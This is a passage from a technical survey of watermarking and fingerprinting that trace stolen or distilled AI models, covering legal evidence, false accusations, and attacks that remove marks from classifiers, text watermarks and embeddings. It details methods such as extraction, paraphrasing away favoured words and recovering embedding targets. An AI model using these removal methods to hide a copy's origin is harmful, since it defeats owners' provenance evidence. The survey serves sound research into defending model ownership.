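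*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that each claimant commit not only to the triggers but also to the threshold, the method for measuring the innocent hit rate, and the rule for combining several keys. Otherwise an accuser could adjust the test after seeing the result. *MeMark* warns that someone could also register many keys and wait for one to match. If the standard gives each key a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an innocent model, an accuser with 10,000 unrelated keys should expect about ten matches against any such model. A judge therefore needs to know how many keys each claimant has registered and set a stricter standard for those with many.

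### A judge who checks or makes the triggers

A trusted judge could train several independent models and try the accuser's triggers on them. If the test flags all of these models as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. Adversarial examples that work on competitors' unseen models should usually fail this check. However, an accuser could bring repeated disputes to learn about the judge's models and then build triggers that don't work on them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting disputes or charging for them.

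The judge could instead generate the triggers, which would restore the random draw that the significance test depends on. However, owners would have to involve the judge every time they released a watermarked model, even though few would ever have a dispute. This approach also cannot work for DAWN, because its triggers are customers' own queries. Customers could sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them later, but a dishonest owner could still arrange for a customer to send altered images.

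Developers could also make their own models resistant to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but training took 3 to 30 times as long and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. A rate of 32.5% would still exceed the middle threshold for random-label triggers, and innocent developers would have to accept the slower training and lower accuracy. Asokan, who worked on the study, concluded in 2025 that protection against false accusations "needs improvement".

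### Keeping the triggers secret

In *iSeal* (2025), a system for language models, the judge keeps the test prompts and sends them to the suspect's API. The owner therefore cannot swap in more favourable prompts, and the suspect's operator does not know in advance which prompts to block.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need to trust a judge with the secret triggers, because they show that a model matches the triggers without revealing them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, which lets an owner prove that a secret trigger makes a model produce the owner's signature. Anyone can check the proof, and this requires sending only a few kilobytes.

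Whoever builds this proof needs the model's parameters, because they have to run the model inside the cryptographic calculation. An owner who can reach the suspect model only through an API would need its operator's help. The proof also shows only that the trigger works. It would be just as valid if the accuser had made the trigger as an adversarial example, so the judge would still need a way to check where the trigger came from.

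### Private copies and shared origins

None of these tests can be run on a copy that is used only in private. An operator who learns of a dispute could also replace the model before the judge tests it, so the owner should collect the suspect model's answers early and have a third party record them.

Two models can resemble each other because they have a common ancestor. If two companies fine-tune the same open model, a fingerprint based on general behaviour may make each look like a copy of the other. A watermark in the open model would appear in both. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests several possible ancestors together and returns a set that contains all the true ancestors with at least a chosen probability. This suits such cases better than a verdict of "stolen" or "independent".

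Public training data can have a similar effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that language models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned descendants. High agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence of copying. Agreement on secret triggers with random answers is much stronger evidence, because similar training data would not lead an independent model to those answers.

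### What a match could establish in law

A match can show that a suspect model probably came from the owner's, directly or through another copy, but not who sent the queries or whether they had permission. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* recommends that an auditor report only that the evidence favours one claimant, "while leaving legal ownership undetermined".

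Breach of contract is perhaps the most direct claim, because a service's terms can forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. The owner must then connect the copy to someone who accepted those terms. An account-level watermark such as DAWN's would help most with this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of violating its terms, alleging more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

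A trade secret claim requires the owner to show that the copier obtained the secret improperly. The law generally permits reverse engineering, such as taking apart a product bought in a shop. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing view that a model's learned representations are a secret that its owner chose to make available only through controlled access. According to an analysis from Rutgers University, a lawsuit filed on 26 February 2025 would test whether extracting data from a generative AI system counts as misappropriation.

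A watermark could help prove that the defendant used the trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 case, WeRide v. Kun Huang, in which the plaintiff could not yet compare the two companies' code. The court relied on an expert's opinion that the defendant could not have developed its self-driving capabilities independently. A very small p-value from an honestly run trigger test would support the same kind of argument.

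Copyright looks less promising. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that training on a model's answers does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine, because the answers have no human author and the law does not protect functional behaviour. In Getty Images v Stability AI, an English court held in 2025 that a model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training images because they did not store those images (Orrick, *Pixels at Dawn*, 2025).

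On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the owner of a model that turns photographs into cartoon characters. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, but not under copyright. The court relied on a direct comparison of Douyin's model with the defendant's, which was highly similar in architecture and layer data. The defendant offered no evidence of substantial differences. A copy made through an API could have a different architecture and parameters, so this kind of comparison might reveal nothing.

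A limited search found no case from 2025 or 2026 in which a model watermark served as evidence of copying, though one may exist. Getty's dispute with Stability, which involved a different kind of mark, suggests how courts might treat such evidence. The question was how often Stability's model produced images with visible Getty watermarks. Barry Sookman's *Trademark infringement and AI the Getty and Cohere cases* (2025) reports that some marks appeared only with prompts designed to produce them. After reviewing both sides' experiments, the judge wrote that she could "arrive at no determination as to the statistical probability" of the marks appearing. A model owner would face similar doubts without an agreed way to choose triggers and measure how often models that were not copied respond to them as the watermarked model does.

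The other dispute involved a planted marker, which Reddit (2025) called "the digital equivalent of marked bills" in a complaint filed in New York against the AI search company Perplexity. According to PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access*, Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and Perplexity's service reproduced its contents within hours. In 2026 the judge allowed Reddit's central claims to proceed. Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* notes that the ruling did not decide whether anyone had broken the law. The case concerns scraped web pages, and a unique post is easier to explain to a court than a statistical excess of planted answers.

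## How well watermarks survive attempts to remove them

A thief who expects the owner to test a stolen model with secret triggers has a reason to damage the watermark first. Designers usually report that their watermarks survive such attempts, but they also choose which attacks to test. Other researchers have often found the same watermarks much weaker.

### One test for eleven schemes

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes against the same 29 attacks. The schemes included Uchida and colleagues' weight bits, Adi and colleagues' random-label triggers, entangled watermarks and DAWN. Some of the attacks were known ways of removing watermarks, and others were ordinary ways of deriving one model from another that nobody had tried against a watermark.

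The original models classified images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it pushed the watermark below a detection threshold and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points. To set the thresholds, the researchers measured how well unmarked models (30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet) matched 100 random keys per scheme. They accepted a 5% false positive rate, which favours the owner because a stricter threshold would have counted more watermarks as removed. They also let both the owner and the attacker choose their best settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

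No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for entangled watermarks and by at most two for the others. No single attack removed all eleven watermarks from the ImageNet models, but a combination of two attacks removed them all on both datasets.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, pruning sets some of its weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Each can change the weights that produce the watermark's planted answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs reinforces only ordinary answers, so a model can gradually lose the planted ones while staying accurate. Pruning does the most damage when the watermark depends on units the main task hardly uses.

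Lukas and colleagues found that attacks on the weights removed every watermark except the entangled one on ImageNet. The watermark of Uchida and colleagues, which stores bits in the weights, resisted all the standard attacks of this type and was removed only by one designed for it. An inventor who tried only the standard attacks would therefore have judged it safe.

Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models with five trigger-based marks. All five faded, and none was consistently the most durable. Two of the researchers had invented the mark that usually faded fastest, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour their own work. Triggers that all shared one planted answer generally lasted longer than triggers with varied answers. Owners therefore have to weigh durability against strength of evidence, because varied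 answers drawn at random are the strongest evidence against an innocent match.

Ngo and colleagues restored some watermarks that fine-tuning had weakened, a few of them completely, by retraining the models on the owner's original data without any triggers. After mild fine-tuning, the weights are still near their old values, and retraining on the old data can move them back. An owner could use this method if a judge held the suspect model or if its operator let customers fine-tune it. The method did not work on extracted copies, whose weights had never been near the original's.

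Designers of newer watermarks report better resistance to removal. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepTracer kept a success rate of at least 56.70% under fine-tuning. *SEW* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and pruning weakened its new watermark only after ruining the model's accuracy.

### Altering or refusing the triggers

Someone running a copy can also leave the weights alone and blur or compress every incoming image, which may destroy a faint pattern that a trigger depends on while keeping ordinary objects recognisable. Lukas and colleagues found that such changes often weakened marks but seldom removed them. For example, smoothing or reconstructing the images defeated the abstract triggers of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.

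An operator might instead refuse any query that looks like a test. Abstract pictures stand out among photographs of ships and frogs, so triggers that resemble ordinary queries should be harder to block. For language models, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely bypassed the ownership checks of ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. They note that earlier tests had mostly covered harmless changes, such as further fine-tuning, rather than deliberate evasion.

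### Training a new copy

Lukas and colleagues found that extraction was the most effective type of attack. It worked best when the copier started with a network already trained on other images, as the copier in the running example does. They suspect that such a network keeps its own low-level features, so a mark tied to the original's low-level features does not carry over. Entangled watermarks survived in copies trained from scratch with the original's design, but not in copies that started with an already trained network.

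On CIFAR-10, a copier who started this way needed only about 5,000 photographs, compared with 20,000 for training from scratch. The answers would cost $2.50 at $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Lukas and colleagues write that this attack alone removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show that DAWN survived the attack on that dataset and was removed only by one designed for DAWN.

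These copiers had photographs from the same distribution as the model's training data. When copiers used photographs from another collection, their copies of the CIFAR-10 models kept almost all the watermarks, and they could not make an accurate copy on ImageNet.

Newer tests give conflicting results on how much of a mark survives extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* reports that out-of-distribution triggers failed in every hard-label copy on four datasets, including copies of ordinary neural networks. Matches fell to chance level, although the copies were accurate. Ngo and colleagues also used hard labels, but most of their marks on one common network design kept an acceptable success rate when the triggers came from an unrelated collection.

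The results for entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10 vary even more. Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both measured success rates below 10% in hard-label copies, while Ngo and colleagues found between 65% and 69% for three kinds of trigger. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measured more than 99%. The teams used different triggers, queries and training settings, so an owner cannot use any of these figures to predict the result for another model.

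### Removing a mark that a copy has inherited

Xiao and colleagues also studied whether a copier can remove a watermark that has survived extraction. They re-tested four schemes on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 queries, then tried to remove the marks with eight existing methods and one of their own. The table shows watermark success rates for one of their two extraction attacks. The last column shows the effect of their own method on the original models, not the copies.

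| Scheme | Unmarked model | Original | Copy | Original after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | 17.53% | 99.88% | 99.65% | about 9% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96% | 96.50% | 99.20% | 7.64% |
| Blend | 1.53% | 99.85% | 42.96% | 9.80% |
| MBW | 10.00% | 100% | 10.00% | 4.00% |

None of the eight older methods removed every watermark. The new method cut each watermark's success rate by about 89 percentage points or more and lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 points. It needs access to the model's weights, which people who copy a model have for their own copy, and in these tests it used 5% of the in-distribution data.

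Xiao and colleagues write that all the marks fell below the rates for unmarked models, but their figures show this for only two of the four. The owners of the other two might still have evidence that their models were stolen. With 100 triggers, the cleaned MEA-Defender model would give seven or eight planted answers, and an unmarked model about one. If the triggers behaved independently, an unmarked model would give seven or more only about six times in 100,000, so a mark that looks almost gone can still be detectable.

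Xiao and colleagues designed the attack partly to promote a replacement watermark. They report that this watermark kept a success rate of roughly 65% to 89% in copies after the same attack, but on a more lenient measure that also counts a second answer as a match.

### Marking the training images

An owner can avoid planted answers by marking the training data. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced radioactive data, a way to show that someone trained a model on a particular image collection. The owner slightly alters some of the images but keeps their correct labels.

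The owner first needs a network that turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and a secret random direction u in the space of those features. For each image to be marked, the owner then looks for an altered version x̃ that minimises

−(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The first term pushes the features along u. The other two keep the altered image and its features close to the originals, and λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly they do so. The weights of a model trained on enough of these images tend to shift towards u.

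An owner who obtains a suspect model's weights can measure this lean and calculate a p-value. With an API that returns scores, the owner can instead measure how much better the model fits the marked images than their unaltered versions. This difference should be above zero only for models trained on the marked data.

In *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, Tekgul and Asokan (2022) tested whether a dataset's watermark passes to an extracted copy of a model trained on it. They trained the original models on datasets in which 10% or 20% of the images were watermarked, then copied each model using 100,000 ImageNet images and soft labels.

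| Training data | Images per class | Share marked | p-value from the copy's weights | Result through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.00009 | 0.160 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 20% | 0.0006 | 0.240 |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.034 |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.062 |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10% | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20% | 0.032 | 0.071 |
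| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10% | 0.018 | −0.020 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20% | 0.0002 | 0.143 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 10% | 5 in a billion | −0.033 |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 500 | 20% | below 1 in 10¹⁹ | 0.198 |

The mark passed to most of the copies, even though the copier never saw a marked image or received a planted answer. At Tekgul and Asokan's 5% standard, the test on the weights failed only for the smallest collection. At a standard of 1 in 1,000, it would also fail for the 30-class copies and one of the 50-class copies.

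The API test succeeded for eight of the ten copies. Unmarked models all scored below zero, but the test has no statistical guarantee, so a score of 0.002 is hard to interpret. Tekgul and Asokan attribute the two failures to the copies' large losses of accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two copies of the full CIFAR-100 models each lost almost seven points and the test failed for only one of them. The share of marked images probably matters too.

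They left fine-tuning and pruning to future work. Their copier also received full scores, so the mark might not pass through hard labels.

Researchers have since extended the idea to image generators. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) calls a generator's watermark radioactive if it reappears in the images of a second generator trained on the first one's output. *BitMark* (2025) introduced a radioactive watermark for models that build an image piece by piece, and reported that earlier work had found no such property in watermarks for diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *SERUM* (2026) then reported the first radioactive watermark for diffusion models. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark 52.30% of the time after a light form of fine-tuning, and 77.12% and 96.76% of the time in two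 fully fine-tuned models.

### What removal costs

A watermark that can be removed might still deter theft if removing it cost about as much as training a model honestly.

Lukas and colleagues spent $43 training their ImageNet model from scratch, which took about 100 hours on a rented graphics processor. Extracting a copy without the watermark, starting from a pretrained network, took 23 hours and cost about $10. They conclude that the price of computing "is likely not a deterrent".

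Their figures leave out the query fees. The ImageNet copier needed at least 500,000 in-distribution photographs, and at $0.50 per 1,000 answers, the queries would cost $250. With that fee included, training a model without copying would be cheaper for anyone who already had labelled images. A copier mostly saves the expense of labelling, so whether copying is cheaper depends far more on the price of labels than on the watermark.

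The watermark also added little or no work for the copier in this case, because ordinary extraction removed it. A mark that survives extraction takes extra work to remove, but in tests by Xiao and colleagues this required only a small set of images and some further training, and it lowered accuracy by about a point. Someone who steals the model file itself may need to do even less, since Lukas and colleagues removed some of the marks on CIFAR-10 with a negligible amount of computing time.

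The better argument for deterrence is that thieves do not have the triggers, so they cannot check whether they have removed the mark. A company with a lot to lose in court might not take that risk. None of these studies measured whether this uncertainty deters theft.

### What the impossibility results cover

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarking is impossible for generative models under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output much worse. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality. It also assumes that repeating these changes can turn one good output into a wide range of others. Most of those others will not carry the mark, because a watermark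 found in most good outputs would also be found in outputs that were never watermarked.

This theorem is about watermarks in text or images, not in models. It does not carry over directly to a classifier's answers, because a photograph of a ship has only one correct label, which leaves no equally good answers to move between. Applying it to a model's weights would require small changes that keep the model accurate and eventually reach a wide range of other accurate models. A thief can easily check accuracy, but that does not show whether small changes could reach so many models.

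Adi and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with enough resources can train an unmarked model from scratch. Lukas and colleagues stress that their results do not show watermarking to be impossible, since they tested only particular schemes.

Some proofs also show that watermarks survive changes to the model, but only limited ones. One of the five schemes that Ngo and colleagues tested guarantees that the mark survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. Fine-tuning can exceed that size, and an extracted copy has entirely new weights. In the study's fine-tuning tests, all five marks faded, including this one.

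## Watermarks in the text that language models produce

Text leaves more room for a watermark than a classifier's hard labels do, because most sentences can continue in several equally good ways. A language model's owner can use a secret key to influence which continuation the model produces and still give the customer a good answer.

### Counting favoured words

The scheme on which many others build is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. As Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, the service takes three steps for each token:

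1. Combine the secret key with the last few tokens, and use the result to seed a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to put a fixed share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. Add a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, then choose the next token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of getting a green token by e^δ, which is about 20 when δ = 3. If the green tokens have a combined probability of 25%, this raises it to 87%. But if a single red token has a probability of 99.9%, the green tokens' combined probability rises only from 0.1% to 2%. The watermark is therefore weaker in sums, facts and code, where the next token is often nearly certain, than in essays.

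The lists change with the preceding tokens, so readers see no favourite words. Someone with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If half the vocabulary is green and each word counts as one token, a 200-word passage of unmarked text would have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A passage of that length with 130 green words would have z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would reach 130 only about once in 75,000 passages. A 40-word passage with the same share of green words, 26, would be weak evidence of a watermark, because unmarked text reaches that count about once in 25 passages.

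### Watermarks that keep the probabilities

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes only the source of the random numbers the model uses to choose each token. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and compares them in a knockout tournament. In each round, every token in the vocabulary has a value of 0 or 1, computed from the key and the preceding tokens, and a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0.

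Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the key has no effect. When they differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen words have a 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Over many different contexts, though, each word still wins half the time. If only one word fits, both candidates are the same and the text is not marked at that point.

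Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and does not mention distillation. According to United Nations University, the marking applies worldwide to models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and includes the API, through which a copier would normally collect answers. The mark contains no information about the customer, so it could help show that a copy learned from Claude, but not which account supplied the text. For a classifier, DAWN's lists of wrong answers can identify the account. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman wrote in November 2026 that most people still had no way to test for the mark.

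### How a copy inherits the mark

If the key favours "cold" over "chilly" after the word "very", the copier's training text contains "very cold" unusually often, and the copy learns to write it that often too. The copy picks up thousands of such preferences, although the copier never sees the key. Two early studies showed that models can learn a watermark from text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues deliberately trained the watermark into a model's weights so that it would write marked text without special sampling. This is useful for developers who release their models, because users could otherwise switch off the special sampling.

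In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues studied the case in which the copier does not cooperate. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The table shows how the strength of the evidence depended on what the owner could see.

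| What the owner sees of the suspect | Owner has the text the copier collected | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Token probabilities | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Token probabilities | No | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Text only | No | 10% | about 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most realistic for a copier who hides behind many accounts and sells access to the copy through an API. The owner then needs a lot of text from the suspect model. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens, which they estimate would take around 10,000 queries.

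They counted each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once, and ignored combinations whose preceding tokens already appeared in a marked prompt. Without these rules, the text-only test gave innocent models an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, because a model can repeat one accidental match hundreds of times or copy green words from the prompt.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the language of the text being tested. When Sander and colleagues trained a copy on watermarked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ for its English output, but between about 10⁻² and 10⁻⁸ for its output in four other languages.

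### How many preceding words the key uses

A copy learns the preference for "cold" after "very" only if "very" appears often enough in its training text. If the key depends on three preceding tokens instead of one, most three-token sequences appear rarely or never, so the copy has little chance to learn which tokens the key favours after them.

Pan and colleagues measured this effect by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama on 200,000 watermarked answers from GLM-4-9b-chat. They tested a million tokens of the copy's text at a time. With one preceding token, the p-values were almost zero for both kinds of watermark. With two, the green list still gave a p-value of about 10⁻²³, but SynthID-Text gave 0.58. With three, neither watermark was detectable.

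In the SynthID-Text test with two preceding tokens, the copy may have carried a faint watermark. Unmarked text should have a median p-value near 0.5, but in this test it was 0.99. The copy's median was lower, at 0.58, so a better calibrated test might have found a difference.

Anthropic writes only that its key works with "a few words that come before", so outsiders cannot tell how easily a copied model would inherit the watermark. Using fewer preceding words makes the copied model more likely to inherit it, but also makes it easier for a copier to work out which words the key favours.

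### Getting rid of an inherited mark

Pan and colleagues tested three ways for a copier to avoid the watermark. The first was to have another model paraphrase all the training text. The second was to compare the copy before and after training, estimate which words the key makes more likely, and steer the paraphrases away from those words. The third left the training text unchanged and used the same estimates to adjust the trained copy's word choices as it generated text.

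The table shows results for keys that use one preceding token, with p-values for 30,000 tokens of the copy's text. MT-Bench is a test of written answers, scored out of ten. The model scored 2.64 on it before it learned from the marked answers.

| What the copier does | Green list, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID-Text, p-value | SynthID-Text, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 |
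| Paraphrases the training text | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 0.015 | 3.05 |
| Paraphrases away from favoured words | 0.74 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Adjusts the copy's word choices | 0.012 | 4.02 | 0.044 | 4.12 |

Paraphrasing lost much of what the copier had gained, because the paraphrasing model wrote worse answers than the original. Adjusting the copy's word choices preserved almost all of the gain. This adjustment works because a watermark preference depends on only a few preceding tokens, while knowledge depends on the wider context. Averaging over many contexts that end in the same tokens therefore isolates the watermark's effect.

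Pan and colleagues conclude that this third method removes the mark completely, but their figures suggest that a weak mark remains. For the green list, the p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000, roughly as expected from a small, constant bias. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00002. An owner who could collect that much text might still have good evidence.

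Copiers may also weaken a mark unintentionally by training on answers from several companies' models. Pan and colleagues trained a copy on 100,000 answers with a green-list mark and 100,000 with a SynthID-Text mark. The green-list p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and the SynthID-Text p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Some of this weakening must come from halving the number of answers with each mark. Two green lists with exactly opposite keys cancelled out almost entirely, but independent companies would be very unlikely to choose such keys.

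### Newer tests for inherited marks

Several papers from 2026 try to detect the watermark more reliably. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that all three watermarks it tested carried over to copies trained on watermarked reasoning. That test used the copies' token probabilities, which a company selling a copy's answers may not reveal.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that needs only text. They found that training on marked text moves a copy's parameters in two directions, one for learning the task and a much fainter one that depends on the key. Their test looks for the fainter direction as follows:

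1. The owner's model answers a set of questions 1,000 times over, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that the service has never used.
2. For each key, the owner calculates how a small, unrelated model's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives one direction per key.
3. The owner does the same for the suspect's answers to other questions on the same subject.
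4. The owner removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, which reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
5. The owner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000. An innocent model has no connection with any of the keys, so the real one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. This makes the false positive rate easy to justify, but the p-value cannot go below 0.001 without more decoys, and the owner has to generate a full set of answers for each one.

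Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 copies from 24 different starting models, each on 1,900 marked solutions to maths problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the copies when the key used the shortest sequence of words, compared with 29% for the text-only test of Sander and colleagues. With the longest sequence, their test detected 45% and the text-only test 1.3%. Chang and colleagues' test mostly missed copies that had failed to learn the maths.

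The new test also works better when a copier asks the service for less random text. Less randomness leaves fewer choices for the key to influence. When Chang and colleagues halved the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, the older test's detection rate fell from 43% to 7% with the shortest sequence and a 1% false positive rate, while the new test still found every copy.

However, the owner has to guess what kind of questions the copier trained on. In a test of 100 copies trained on one maths collection, the new method detected all of them with questions from that collection, but only 14% with simpler school maths and 5% with programming questions. A copier can also dilute the mark by adding unmarked training data. With the longest sequence, the test did no better than chance when marked solutions made up 10% or less of the training data, and they had to make up about 75% before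 it detected more than nine copies in ten.

Some copiers use a commercial model to score their own model's answers, then train on the scores instead of the commercial model's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a mark in those scores, which gradually trains the copy to favour certain answer forms and ways of solving a problem. The mark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate removal weakened it more than further training did.

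### Marking embeddings

Some services return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, which customers use for tasks such as search. Since there are no words to choose, the owner has to mark the numbers. Peng and colleagues introduced the first such watermark, EmbMarker, in *Are You Copying My Model?* (2023). The owner picks a secret set of trigger words and a secret target embedding w. If e is the original embedding, the customer receives

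Norm((1 − Q) · e + Q · w)

where Norm rescales the list to length 1. Q is the number of trigger words in the text divided by a maximum m, and it stops rising at 1. With m = 3, a text with one trigger word gets a mixture of two parts e and one part w, and a text with three gets the target itself. A copy trained on these embeddings learns to move texts with trigger words towards w. To check a suspect, the owner sends it texts with and without the triggers and compares their distances from w.

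*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) warns that rare trigger words may not transfer the watermark to a copied model. Common words would transfer it more reliably but would distort the embeddings that many honest customers receive. A text with three trigger words gets an embedding that contains nothing about its meaning.

The most damaging criticism came from Shetty and colleagues' *WARDEN* (2024), which showed that a copier can recover the secret target and remove it from the embeddings. The copier compares the service's embeddings with those of an ordinary model and looks for texts whose relative positions differ suspiciously between the two, according to the survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024). *WARDEN* concluded that "any existing system using EmbMarker is vulnerable" and proposed a replacement with several secret targets,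 which are harder to recover.

The trigger words are still a weakness. *WET* (2024) points out that a copier who paraphrases the texts may lose the triggers, so it applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding instead. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) attacks such schemes because the mark doesn't depend on the text's meaning.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (September 2026) ties the mark more closely to what the copier wants by writing a string of bits into statistical properties of the outputs that a copy has to reproduce to imitate the service well. The scheme works for embeddings and for classifiers that return soft labels. Nearly all copies built on four other network designs inherited the mark.

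### Answers that teach less

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes a method that aims to make a copied model perform worse, rather than to trace it. The method chooses tokens that are likely under the original model but would make poor training data.

The owner does not know which model the copier will train, so a smaller model stands in for it. Let q_t be the probability that this stand-in gives to token t, and let L be its loss on a task the owner wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. One small training step on token t changes L by an amount proportional to

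Δ_t = ∇log q_t · ∇L

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the stand-in's parameters. If Δ_t is positive, learning from that token makes the stand-in worse at maths. The service adds λΔ_t to the token's score, where λ sets the strength of the effect.

Calculating a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. The service can instead shift the stand-in's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at maths and see which tokens become more likely, since these are the ones with a positive Δ_t.

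Customers also receive the altered text, so this defence makes the product worse for them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports about a 40% loss of accuracy for the copy when the original model loses 20%. Few companies would accept a 20% loss in a product they sell.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, used the same calculation to improve a watermark. They replaced the copy's loss on a task with its probability of writing a green token, and simplified the result to

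Δ_t = q_t · (1 − G) for a green token, and −q_t · G for a red one

where G is the stand-in's total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "icy" 0.1, both green, and "chilly" 0.3, which is red. G is then 0.7, and the changes are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. An ordinary green list would raise the scores of "cold" and "icy" equally. Here the extra weight goes mostly to the likelier word, which a copy is more likely to learn and which does less harm to the text.

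On school maths problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 without further reducing the original model's accuracy. The improvement is clear, but a p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for accusing someone of stealing a model.

### When the copier keeps training

Most tests of these defences measure the copy as soon as distillation ends. A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to favour the attempts that reach the right answer. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether antidistillation sampling still helps after this further training.

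They set it to three strengths. The low and mild settings reduced the original model's accuracy by about 10% and 30% in relative terms, and the high setting by 86%. The table shows the average accuracy on three maths tests of copies built on two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

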